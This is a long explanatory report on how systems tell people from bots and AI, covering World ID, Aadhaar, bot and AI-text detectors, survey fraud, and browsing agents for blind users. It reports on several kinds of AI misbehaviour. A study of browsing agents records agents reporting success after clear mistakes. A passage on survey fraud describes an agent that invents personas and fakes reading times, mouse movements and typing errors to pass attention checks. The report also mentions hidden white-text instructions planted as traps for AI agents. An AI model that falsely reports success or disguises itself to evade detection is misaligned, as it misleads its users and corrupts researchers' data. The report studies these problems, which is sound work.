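ForkLog reports that the 2026 upgrade introduced several keys per account, key rotation (replacing old keys with new ones) and access recovery. A second key on another device is probably the simplest protection, if the owner sets it up in time. A recovery route that is easy for the owner may also be easy for a thief.

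The phone may also hold the only copy of the Orb's pictures. World expects to change its iris code from time to time, and for some changes it may need the original pictures to recalculate a person's code. Someone who has lost the pictures would have to visit an Orb again, which could mean a long journey.

### What people can prove without a scan

World offers the same lesser credentials to people who can't use an Orb and people who refuse to. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026) lists three kinds of proof in the app, which World released widely in October 2026. Proof of Human shows that someone is a unique person and requires an Orb. Proof of Presence uses a quick check with the phone. Proof of Attributes uses government documents to confirm details such as age or nationality without disclosing the holder's identity.

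None of the weaker proofs fully replaces an Orb scan. Two selfies may show that a live person was present each time, but not that these were two different people. World's selfie service includes a liveness check, which people with facial differences may also fail.

A passport is stronger evidence. Biometric Update's *World ID keeps growing with passport credential option* describes a pilot in Chile, Colombia, Malaysia and South Korea that let people add a passport with a readable chip to their World ID without an iris scan. But someone with two nationalities may have two passports, and Forrester reports that World itself treats document credentials as lower assurance. Many people have no passport at all. In *World Id not available in usa* (2025), a thread on the gaming company Razer's forum, a user in Texas complained that the app refused a driving licence and asked for a passport, which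 they had never needed. World may have changed this since.

Whether these alternatives help depends on the service. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that each company chooses between a selfie, an official document and an Orb scan. A dating app that only wants to keep out automated profiles could reasonably accept a selfie or a passport. A company that gives every new customer $50 has more reason to require an Orb scan, but it could still accept a passport and hold back the money until the account has been active for a while. It would then make a few duplicate payments to people with two passports. If it accepted only Orb scans, people without irises could not sign up.

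### Who asks for World ID, and who has objected

Biometric Update reported that World had enrolled 18 million people with iris scans by April 2026, and that they had used their credentials 150 million times. Those 18 million people are about 0.2% of the world's population, so few general-purpose services could require an Orb scan without losing nearly all their customers, though an employer can more easily ask for one.

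*Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes* (Torpey, 2026) describes how World is approaching employers. World had earlier announced deals with Zoom and the dating app Tinder, and in October World ID became available to all of Zoom's business customers. The system compares the face picture from the Orb, a new selfie and frames from the video call. If all three match, everyone on the call sees a "Human" badge beside the participant. A check lasts 24 hours by default, and an employer can extend this to 30 days. World offers to put an Orb in the office so that staff can enrol there. The investment firms Bain Capital, Pantera Capital and VanEck Funds are among the first partners, but World has not named any bank as a customer.

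In 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. But if most people in a meeting have a badge to show they aren't deepfakes, a colleague with nystagmus who couldn't enrol may look suspicious. An employer could avoid this by accepting other confirmation, such as calling the person back on a known number, and by telling staff that a missing badge isn't evidence of a deepfake.

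Several authorities have restricted World, mostly over privacy and consent. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner ordered it to stop scanning in May 2024 and called its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the biometric data it had collected there, because it had used its cryptocurrency to induce people to consent. The Philippine regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in October 2025 on similar grounds. Authorities in Spain, Portugal and Indonesia have also acted against it. Biometric Update's *Iris / Eye Recognition* reports a Brazilian ban on paying people for biometric data.

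According to Fortune (2025), World replied that it stores no personal information or biometric data. That may be true of its present design, but the whitepaper chapter describes an earlier option for people to have World keep their images. The reply also doesn't address the objection that people agreed to the scan for money. Workers whose employer expects a badge might feel even less free to refuse.

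These orders protect people who don't want a scan, but they can also leave residents without an Orb nearby. If foreign services came to depend on Proof of Human, a whole country's residents could be in the same position as people whose irises the Orb can't capture.

### Fingerprint failures in Aadhaar

Aadhaar has enrolled more than a billion people, usually with ten fingerprints, two iris scans and a photograph. Like World, it compares each new person with everyone already enrolled only once, when they sign up. Most refusals come later, when someone gives their Aadhaar number to collect a benefit and a machine checks whether their finger matches the stored print.

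Fingerprint checks can fail because manual labour wears down the ridges, or because old age flattens them and dries the skin. Poor internet connections and dirty scanners also cause failures. In 2018, the authority that runs Aadhaar told India's Supreme Court that about 12% of authentication attempts for government services failed, compared with 5% for banks and 3% for phone companies. The gap may arise because welfare recipients are more often old or do manual work, but weak village connections could also produce it. The percentages count attempts, so they include failures by people who succeeded on the next try.

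The consequences depend on what the person needed and whether the shop or office has a fallback. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) examines them in the state of Jharkhand, within India's largest welfare programme, which supplies subsidised food. The state government introduced fingerprint authentication at ration shops in random order across 132 subdistricts with 15.1 million beneficiaries, so a difference between early and late subdistricts was probably due to the new requirement.

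Authentication alone did not reduce the average amount of food lost before it reached beneficiaries, and collecting rations took somewhat more time and money. Households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card beforehand received about 10% less. The state later started using the machines' transaction records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Losses to corruption then fell sharply, but so did the amount that legitimate beneficiaries received. During the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to their benefits at some point.

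The economist Jean Drèze and his co-authors, writing in Ideas for India, objected that the researchers' summaries gave the impression of experimental evidence that fingerprint checks reduced corruption, when the study contained none. They are right that the evidence was not experimental. The reduction came with the later change in grain deliveries, which the state did not introduce in random order. The drop was large, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence of harm to households without a linked number, which comes from the randomised comparison.

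### How much of this carries over

Aadhaar checks whether a person is the rightful holder of a particular number, so an old woman refused at a ration shop has not been flagged as a bot, unlike a person blocked by a CAPTCHA. Aadhaar and World also refuse people because of opposite errors. Aadhaar refuses people when it misses a true match, so the size of its database makes no difference to someone collecting rations. World refuses newcomers when it wrongly matches them to someone already enrolled, which becomes more likely as the database grows.

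Aadhaar may also require someone with worn fingertips to pass a fingerprint scan every month, while a World ID holder normally needs the Orb only once. Manual work doesn't wear down irises either, so the 12% is no guide to how often an Orb fails. Some of the 1.5 to 2 million people in Jharkhand had no linked Aadhaar number, which is closer to having no World ID than to failing a scan.

The rules around a check can do as much harm as the sensor, and that lesson does carry over. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) review a decade of such reforms in *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*. In their earlier randomised trial across 157 subdistricts of Andhra Pradesh, biometric payment cards made payments faster and less corrupt without reducing people's access to the programmes. Officials had not made the cards compulsory for everyone, and people without one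 could still be paid.

Aadhaar also has a procedure for enrolling people who lack usable fingerprints or irises. An official records the missing feature as an exception and takes a photograph. World could do something similar by having a trained person examine someone with aniridia and issue a Proof of Human. A corrupt examiner could approve the same person repeatedly, and World couldn't detect this without an iris code. It could limit such abuse by also requiring a passport and capping the exceptions each examiner may grant. If one enrolment in 1,000 were an exception, 18 million enrolments would include about 1,800 false credentials even if a tenth of the exceptions were fraudulent. World couldn't guarantee zero false credentials even without exceptions, because at Daugman's error rates roughly 0.03% of attempts to enrol twice already succeed.

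## Survey takers and account holders judged by what they write

Many platforms have to judge accounts by their posts and answers because they never scan a person's face or irises. Social bot classifiers and AI text detectors score this material. In tests published in 2020 and 2023, both kinds of tool wrongly flagged real people, at much higher rates in some groups than in others. Paid survey platforms now also monitor how people enter their answers, so those who dictate, translate or paste their text risk being wrongly flagged.

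### German politicians mistaken for bots

Botometer estimated how likely it was that a program ran a Twitter account. According to *Public Opinion Manipulation on Social Media*, it calculated more than 1,000 features from an account's profile, friends, network, posting times, language and emotional tone. A model trained on labelled accounts turned these into a score from 0 to 1, where higher meant more bot-like. Researchers chose a threshold for classifying an account as a bot, most often 0.5.

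In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) tested Botometer on accounts that should have been easy to classify. The people included 516 German and 502 American national politicians with official accounts. Most of the bots identified themselves as bots. The researchers collected scores every day for three months in 2019.

Botometer separated the American politicians from bots fairly well, with an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is no better than guessing). For the German politicians, the AUC was only 0.77. The researchers then adjusted the mix of accounts so that 15% were bots, the share they assumed for Twitter as a whole, and applied a strict threshold of 0.76 from an earlier study. Across all the data, 41% of the accounts that Botometer flagged belonged to people. When the German politicians were the human group, 76% did.

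Those percentages are shares of the flagged accounts, not false positive rates. In the German case, Botometer found about 10% of the bots, or 1,500 of the 15,000 in a sample of 100,000 accounts. If those 1,500 bots made up 24% of the flagged accounts, Botometer must also have flagged about 4,750 of the 85,000 human accounts, a false positive rate of 5% to 6%. The same calculation for all the data together gives about 2.5%.

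The threshold of 0.76 came from a study that classified 9.9% of the followers of German parties as bots. If Botometer wrongly flagged followers at the same rate as politicians, about half of those flagged were people. The study could have led readers to dismiss real supporters as fake, though nobody lost an account because of it.

Botometer's developers suggested that some of the German politicians might have automated their accounts. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser checked all 27 politicians with scores above 0.76 by hand and found only one who had automated her account, which copied her Facebook posts to Twitter. Most of the others had hardly used their accounts, so Botometer probably had too little evidence to judge them. Over the three months, 7.4% of the German politicians and 0.6% of the Americans had scores on both sides of the threshold, so whether they were classified as bots could depend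 on the day.

These results are for version 3 of Botometer. Version 4 reached an AUC of 0.99 in testing, but it may not do as well on other accounts. An earlier version reached 0.94 in its developers' tests, while version 3 reached only 0.85 across all of Rauchfleisch and Kaiser's data.

### Essays by people writing in a second language

AI text detectors examine only the words. Many use perplexity, a measure of how well a language model can predict a text. The model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it. If the probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*n*). A text has a perplexity of 10 if every word had a one in ten chance, and 50 if every word had a one in fifty chance. Language models tend to produce likely words, so a detector treats low perplexity as a sign of AI. Other detectors are classifiers trained on examples of human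 and AI writing.

People with a limited vocabulary also tend to choose predictable words. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors flagged 61.2% of the TOEFL essays and 5.2% of the American ones. Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 were flagged by at least one detector.

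All seven detectors flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven should have flagged the same three essays at most. A student who challenged one detector's verdict by trying another might therefore have got the same wrong answer, especially as most of the detectors used the same underlying model, GPT-2.

The TOEFL essays came from a Chinese educational forum, so they don't represent all non-native writers, and the two groups also differed in age and assignment. The researchers avoided much of this problem in a second comparison, which used ChatGPT to change the wording of the essays. When it made the word choices in the TOEFL essays sound more native, the false positive rate fell to 11.8%. When it simplified the words in the American essays, the rate rose from 5.2% to 56.7%. Word choice evidently had a large effect, so honest students could make a false accusation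 of AI use less likely by having AI reword their essays.

The 61.2% may not match the error rate of detectors sold today. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) measured how much human text three leading commercial detectors, including Pangram, flag and how much AI text they miss. Newer detectors may well have reduced the bias that Liang and colleagues found, but only a separate false positive rate for non-native writers could show this.

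Evidence about autistic and dyslexic writers is much weaker. Liang and colleagues tested neither group, and no false positive rate appears to have been published for either. One student's account of a wrongful accusation can show that such errors happen, but not whether they happen more often to autistic students than to others.

It is also unclear whether detectors would flag dyslexic or autistic writers more or less often than other people. Spelling mistakes are hard to predict, so a detector based on perplexity might rate a dyslexic person's unedited text as especially human, but rate it as less human after a spellchecker or writing assistant has corrected it. An autistic writer who prefers formal or repeated phrases might produce text with low perplexity, but autistic people's writing varies as widely as anyone else's.

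### An AI agent that passes attention checks

Online surveys pay people small sums for their answers, which attracts fraud. Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree", to catch people who don't read the questions. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI agent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. The agent used OpenAI's o4-mini, a small model by the standards of late 2026.

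The agent gave each invented participant an age, income, education and home state, and remembered earlier answers to keep later ones consistent. It also imitated human reading times and mouse movements, and made plausible typing mistakes. When a question asked for something few people can do, such as writing code in the programming language FORTRAN, it nearly always declined.

The AI agent's written answers matched the invented person's education. The least educated personas misspelled words more than three times as often as those with a college degree, and one wrote "Govt overreach kill jobs nd raise bills". A researcher therefore can't treat clumsy writing as proof of a human author, just as polished writing doesn't prove that an AI wrote the answer.

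Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US election. Dartmouth's *Sean Westwood Wins PNAS Prize for AI Polling Study* (2026) puts the cost at five cents a response. An attacker would still need accounts on the survey platform and would have to be selected for the poll.

Such agents may still be rare. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study funded by Prolific, a company that recruits survey participants. Prolific's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16% of 400 from Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs. Westwood objected that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outside researchers test the detector.

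The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, which the lead author, Andrew Gordon of Prolific, took as a sign of old-fashioned scripted bots. That is plausible for MTurk, but for the other companies, a false positive rate of 1% would have produced as many flags even with no bots. People who are tired or struggle with English can also give inconsistent answers.

The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes an MTurk study in which Webb and Tangney assumed that anyone who failed an attention check was a bot. A critic, Sulik, replied that people are known to fail these checks at similar rates.

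### Prolific's test of seven methods

Gordon (2026), in *Authenticity checks*, compared seven ways of detecting AI agents in the same survey, which 125 people took and five agents each completed 25 times. One of the agents was Prolific's own, designed to avoid detection.

| Method | Agents caught | People wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific's bot check | 100% | 0% |
| Mouse tracking | 94% | 4% |
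| reCAPTCHA score, threshold 0.9 | 96% | 7% |
| Visual illusions | 100% | 29% |
| Paired questions that should agree | 30% | 15% |
| Attention checks | 32% | 14% |
| Questions that few people can answer | 47% | 31% |

Traditional attention checks flagged about one person in seven, but Westwood's agent failed them only once in 600 tries. The illusions caught every agent but also flagged nearly three people in ten, and a blind participant couldn't attempt them.

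With no errors among 125 people, the false positive rate could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence. Prolific also chose people with the highest approval ratings, so anyone whose answers researchers had often rejected, rightly or wrongly, was unlikely to take part. Gordon reports no separate results for disabled people.

Prolific runs a second check for people who use a chatbot to write their answers. It examines more than 15 behaviours, including pasting text and switching browser tabs, and had a false positive rate of 0.6% in Prolific's own tests. Neither check reads the answers, so an unusual writing style can't count against anyone. The risk shifts to people who enter text in an unusual way.

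Prolific also advertises a precision of 98.7%, which is the share of answers flagged in testing that really involved AI. With a false positive rate of 0.6%, it could reach that precision only if at least 31% of the tested answers involved AI. Prolific's *How do I prevent AI-generated responses in my study?* cites research in which 7.1% of participants used AI after clear instructions not to. At that rate of AI use, precision would be at most about 93%, and at least one in 14 flagged answers would come from an honest participant.

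New participants on Prolific have to show an identity document and record a live video selfie before they can take any survey. Prolific reports that the selfie check wrongly accepts one in 10,000. That figure covers only missed fakes, so it can't be used to estimate how many real people the check turns away, such as people with facial differences.

### What a flag costs a participant

A flagged participant first gets a warning, according to Prolific's *What are authenticity checks?*. Repeated flags can lead to a temporary ban from studies, which Prolific's support staff can't lift or shorten. The researcher may also reject the submission, which normally means no payment. The participant can ask the researcher to reconsider and then open a dispute with Prolific. Before Prolific puts an account on hold because of these flags, a staff member reviews the case.

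Prolific tells participants that a false positive rate of 0.6% gives honest people "very little to worry about". That is fair for a single study, but some people take many. If errors were independent, someone who completed 100 checked studies would have a 45% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. If the errors instead fell on the same people every time, six participants in 1,000 would be flagged in study after study. A temporary ban would not prevent further flags, because they would enter text the same way afterward.

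Someone who isn't confident in English might copy the question into a translation tool in another tab, write an answer in their own language, translate it and paste it back. A dyslexic participant might write in a word processor with a better spellchecker. Both would switch tabs and paste, like someone who uses ChatGPT. Dictated text might look pasted too. No published test appears to measure how Prolific's checks classify any of these people, so the risk is inferred from the behaviours the checks record.

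Prolific recognises part of the problem and advises researchers against making their own checks for typing speed and screen focus, because these wrongly flag fast typists and people working from notes. It also warns against hiding instructions, such as an order to include the word "banana", in white text on a white background. Sighted people normally don't see the text, but a screen reader may read it aloud, and a blind participant who follows the instruction then looks like an AI.

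A separate Prolific page for researchers, *What are authenticity checks?*, also warns them not to use the bot check in a study that "requires accessibility tools". But some participants need a screen reader to take any study, even though few studies require one. A researcher running an ordinary opinion survey would see no reason to switch the check off, and Prolific's own survey builder has both checks on by default.

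Other guidance does not account for these participants. WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide* says that people who aren't using AI have no need to copy instructions or paste answers, because they would type directly. It also treats a jumping pointer as a sign of an AI agent, although some assistive technology produces the same jumps.

Researchers could reduce the harm by paying for flagged answers even when they exclude them from the analysis. Suppose 71 of 1,000 participants use AI, and the check flags all of them along with six honest people. At $3 each, paying all 77 would cost $231, most of it going to people who broke the rules. That seems a modest price for making sure the six honest people get paid, though the policy might attract more AI users over time. It also wouldn't protect the research. If the six are mostly disabled people or recent immigrants, the survey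 loses the answers of people who are already hard to reach.

### Help with wording and full automation

A person who asks a chatbot to correct their grammar still reads the survey question, decides what to answer and submits the response, unlike someone who hands the survey to an AI browsing agent. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, call partial use of AI "mediation" and handing over the whole task "delegation".

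Researchers may have good reasons to forbid both. A chatbot's phrasing would spoil the data in a study of how people express grief, though it might make no difference in a survey about rent. But someone who breaks a rule about wording is still a person, and a platform that treats them as a bot may ban their account when it only needed to ask for a new answer.

The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a survey of about 800 Prolific participants in which about two-thirds had never used AI for open questions and about a quarter sometimes used it for help with writing. The most common reason for using AI was difficulty expressing their thoughts, which is presumably more common among people with a language disability or limited English.

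Text detectors blur this distinction because they estimate where the words came from, and a polished or translated answer may contain a person's ideas in a model's words. Copying and pasting are just as ambiguous. In a pilot study by Rilla and colleagues, 45% of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. Some answers were clearly written by AI, but the 45% also includes anyone who copied the question into a dictionary or pasted from their own notes.

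Prolific, too, once used a single check for chatbot text, agents and text copied from websites, according to an October 2025 version of its *What is an authenticity check*. It added a separate bot check in February 2026 and now tells researchers to read the two results independently. A participant who used a translator could still be flagged for pasting, but the researcher would have no reason to conclude that a program had completed the survey.

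### Reddit's request for proof

The discussion site Reddit also distinguishes between automated accounts and people who write with AI. In a March 2026 post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)", it announced labels for permitted bots and human verification for suspicious accounts. Reddit wrote that verification "will be rare and will not apply to most users", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods*. It doesn't plan to act against people who use AI to write their posts, and leaves bad posts to voters and moderators.

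Signs of automation, such as unusually fast posting, can trigger a request for proof that the account holder is human. Someone who answers many questions with saved text could post that fast, and so could a person with a speech or movement disability who uses software that stores whole phrases.

Reddit prefers passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a phone, computer or small hardware key and typically unlocked with a fingerprint, face or PIN. Reddit admits that this shows only that "a human probably did something", since a bot's operator could unlock a passkey and then let the bot continue. Passkeys are still a fairly good fallback for wrongly suspected people, because the check doesn't depend on how they write or post, and they can use a PIN instead of a face or fingerprint scan.

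The other proofs Reddit accepts are government identity documents and biometric services from outside companies, such as World ID. Reddit calls document checks the least private and least preferred option, but says that countries such as the UK and Australia require them. Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* reports that Reddit would begin with methods on the user's own device and may restrict accounts that fail. Biometric Update's article on the announcement doesn't mention a way to appeal.

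A user wrongly flagged by Reddit's older spam filter may have learned little about why. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) describes a 2021 fault that briefly let volunteer moderators see the filter's records. In one example, the record of a removed comment includes a spam score for the text, the account's age (about an hour and a half), its reputation points, four reports from other users, its email provider and its browser details. Moderators normally saw only that "Auto" had removed the comment, so they couldn't have told its writer whether the words or the new account had led to the removal.

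Reddit's newer AI systems stop about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day, according to *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026). If 1% of those were legitimate, a hypothetical rate, the systems would wrongly stop about 250 a day.

Someone who loses a Reddit account can still read most discussions without one. Rijo (2026), in *Reddit plans to make logins the norm*, reports that 77.7 million of the site's 130.3 million daily visitors in the second quarter of 2026 were not logged in. If Reddit requires a login for most reading, a person who can't prove that they are human could lose access to much of the site as well as the ability to post.

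## Disabled people who browse through an AI agent

A blind person can ask an AI browsing agent to fill in a form or find a train ticket, instead of working through the page with a screen reader. The visit is automated, but the agent is acting for that person. In small studies, agents saved blind people a lot of time but often got the task wrong. Many site operators have reasons to refuse agents, and they can't tell from the traffic which agents are working for someone who has no other practical way to use the page.

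### What blind people did with agents

In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) gave a browsing agent to two totally blind and two legally blind people, none of whom had used one before. For a week, the participants tried it on everyday tasks such as shopping, booking travel and scheduling meetings. They made 576 requests that the agent could in principle have carried out.

| What happened | Requests | Share |
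|---|---|---|
| The agent did the task correctly | 189 | 33% |
| It reported success after a clear mistake | 113 | 20% |
| It reported success, but the request had left out details it needed | 107 | 19% |
| It reported success after picking one of several valid options | 75 | 13% |
| It did not finish | 92 | 16% |

The 33% is a strict count. When someone asked for the cheapest sparkling water and several flavours cost the same, the researchers counted the agent's arbitrary choice as wrong, even though the person might have liked it. But in 95% of such cases the participants never realised there was a choice, so they had little chance to object.

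The same four people also compared the agent with a screen reader alone, on six tasks each. They completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, a difference of only about four tasks. The difference in speed was much larger, at 42 seconds per task with the agent and 217 without it.

Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, followed eight blind people for three weeks as they gave an agent 1,258 commands. The agent, which used OpenAI's GPT-5, worked in desktop programs such as Word and Excel, so the results are only an indirect guide to websites. It completed 52.5% of the commands and got partway through another 34%. In one case it started saving a document as a PDF but never pressed the final Save button. The same mistake on a booking site could leave someone believing they had bought a ticket when they hadn't.

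Some participants never gave the agent access to their banking, passwords or personal documents, so the 52.5% covers only what they were willing to hand over. One said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important." Peng and colleagues' participants wanted the agent to describe the alternatives, announce what it was doing and confirm the result. They also wanted instructions for doing the task by hand when the agent failed.

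Peng and colleagues then built Morae, an agent that pauses when a request leaves a choice open. On tasks that called for a pause, it succeeded 65.6% of the time, compared with 50.8% for OpenAI's Operator. On other tasks, it did worse than Operator (44.8% against 55.5%), partly because it sometimes paused unnecessarily. Ten blind or low-vision people who tried both agents completed more tasks with Morae and felt more in control of their choices.

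All these agents ran on models much weaker than those of late 2026, so current ones probably make fewer clear mistakes. Users would still have to tell a better model which flavour they prefer. *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies* (Colazzo and Anzillotti, 2026) reports that browsing through an agent was fluid and flexible for a low-vision technology expert, but one expert's experience is weak evidence of how beginners would manage.

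These success rates may not carry over to people with a motor impairment, who might save even more time. Suppose a switch user needs ten seconds for each selection. A booking that takes 120 selections, including typed letters, would take 20 minutes, while a short request to an agent that takes 30 selections would take five. A sighted switch user can also watch the agent and stop it before it buys the wrong ticket.

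### Automated and human at once

A shop that blocks a blind customer's AI agent has detected the agent correctly but has also refused a customer, and its error rates won't include that refusal. Suppose blind customers make 1,000 visits, 700 directly and 300 through agents. If the shop blocks every agent and wrongly blocks 7 of the direct visits, its false positive rate for direct visits is 1%, but it has refused 307 of the 1,000 visits.

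A test that can only label visits "human" or "bot" has no correct label for those 300 visits. *AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* proposes that a site should instead be able to verify that the visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action in question. The site could also consider how much the agent does. An agent that loads 50 pages in an hour costs a shop about as much to serve as a busy customer, but one that loads 50,000 costs far more.

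A concert-goer might give an agent a credential to buy two tickets for one show, for no more than $150, before Friday. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes basing such credentials partly on OAuth 2.0, a protocol that already lets people give one service limited access to their account at another without sharing the password. This might reassure people who don't share their passwords with their agents. The site would not need to know that the user is disabled.

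The standards are unfinished. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a draft from July, identifies seven gaps, including the lack of a standard record of which agent used whose credential for what. The OAuth working group formally took on agents that act for users in June 2026, and several dozen drafts now cover part of the problem.

### How an agent signs its requests

Web Bot Auth is a more limited method that is already in use. It lets an agent's operator prove that a request came from its service. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* applies it to agents that act for many different users, as well as to crawlers that work for a single company. It works roughly like this:

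1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key where sites can find it.
2. When the agent requests a page, the operator's software uses the private key to sign some details of the request, including the site's name and an expiry time.
3. The request carries the signature and a pointer to the matching public key.
4. The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, checks the signature with the public key.
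5. If the signature is valid, the site applies its rule for that operator, which may be to admit the agent, challenge it or block it.

A thief who copies a signature can't use it on another site or after it expires.

A valid signature proves that the sender had access to the operator's private key. It doesn't prove that a language model was involved, because an ordinary script can also use an authenticated agent identity, as Xu and Li point out. It also doesn't identify the user. The site can't tell whether the user asked for a purchase, or whether the last thousand requests came from one user or many.

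Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduces continuing checks on whether approved bots respect sites' wishes, such as a request to slow down. If an agent lost its approval because of a few of its many users, the rest would lose access too, much as Tor users suffer for other people's abuse.

Approval may soon matter for payments. Lohe and Allen explain in *Securing agentic commerce* that Visa and Mastercard both use Web Bot Auth in schemes that help shops recognise approved shopping agents. A disabled person whose agent lacks approval might be able to fill a basket but not pay.

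### Agents without a signature

A missing signature is weak evidence that a visitor is an agent, because people who browse directly don't sign their requests either. A site that wants to block unsigned agents has to detect them another way, such as by their pointer movements. It may then also block screen reader users who have never used an agent.

Some legitimate agents will remain unsigned. An agent that runs entirely on the user's computer can't safely contain its maker's private key, because anyone who installed the program could extract it. Small operators may struggle to join Cloudflare's programme. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the programme "centralized and curated" and says an operator has to apply, meet Cloudflare's policy and send enough traffic. An agent designed for a few hundred switch users might never send enough.

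Operators may also decide that signing isn't worth it unless sites treat signed agents better than unsigned ones, since an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

### Cloudflare's November 2026 proposal

Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) proposes restoring the link between a site and the person behind an agent. It mainly concerns agents that run on their operators' servers, such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots. According to Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026), the central principle is that users and sites should have the same business relationship, and everyone involved the same security responsibilities, whether or not the user goes through an agent. A site should be able to recognise and serve a user who comes through an agent, and hold that user accountable.

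Cloudflare wants open standards that let an agent prove what it is and who it works for, and it sets out four levels of user identity. A new coalition, Trusted Agent Delegation, will take the work to standards bodies. Cloudflare had not named the coalition's members when Rijo wrote about it on 8 November.

In the meantime, Cloudflare's customers can use a "Hashed User ID" to act against one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent. The ID is a hash, a code calculated from other data, here presumably the account name. Someone who sees only the code can't read the name from it, which gives the user some privacy. Cloudflare's own network generates the codes, according to the company's *Follow the thread* (2026).

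Whoever keeps the records can still follow what the account does, because the code has to stay the same from one visit to the next for the site to use it to block anyone. If the code were a plain hash of an email address, someone with a list of addresses could calculate the code for each and look for matches. Adding a secret key to the calculation prevents this as long as the key stays secret. Using a different code for each site would also make it harder for sites to combine their records.

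The identity levels could create another privacy problem, because higher levels presumably reveal more about the user. If sites required a high level just to read a page, people who depend on an agent would have to disclose more than people who browse directly. An agent that carried its user's anonymous token might avoid this.

Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) also describes a control that lets customers block some agents only on pages that carry advertising. If a newspaper with ads on its article pages used this control, a blind reader might be able to manage a subscription through an agent but not read the articles.

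### Amazon's dispute with Perplexity

Parvez (2026) reports in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that sites block some agents for security and others as policy, and mistake some for scrapers. Cloudflare argues that sites bear nearly all the costs when agents cause trouble, for instance when a customer disputes an order. Agents can also work around the clock and do many things at once, which sites built for people may not have planned for.

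In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose AI assistant can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon complained that Comet broke its terms of service, made shopping worse and created privacy weaknesses, according to EMARKETER's *AI shopping agents may be harder to shut out of ecommerce sites*. It also argued that it had to filter out AI-generated advertising views before charging advertisers. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to stop its customers from using Comet because agents don't see the advertising, according to Shepparton News' *Amazon loses ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*. Amazon could well have had that motive and still be right about some of the risks.

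Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that Amazon accused the assistant of not identifying itself as an AI agent. On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. It reasoned that Amazon had not authorised the access and that permission from its customers made no difference.

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the injunction on 4 August. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's account of how the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers, so Perplexity had probably not broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against unauthorised access.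 WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes this as the first federal appeals ruling on how that law applies to AI agents.

Amazon asked the full court to reconsider and called the tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on 10 September. That left in place the August ruling, which had sent the case back to the district court. The ruling doesn't require Amazon to make its site work with Comet, so Amazon can still try to detect and block the assistant.

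### When the agent is assistive technology

The idea that the user accesses the site with the assistant's help would also fit a screen reader. But Amazon's claims were about unauthorised access, not disability, so the ruling doesn't settle whether a site must accept an agent that a disabled customer depends on. It is unclear whether any court, regulator or disability organisation has taken a position on this.

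The harm from refusing an agent depends partly on how accessible the site is. If a shop works well with a screen reader, a blind customer can still buy things without an agent, though perhaps much more slowly. If the checkout doesn't work with a screen reader or a keyboard, the customer may be unable to buy anything without another person's help. The shop could fix this by repairing its checkout, but a switch user, who finds every selection slow, may still need an agent on a well-built page.

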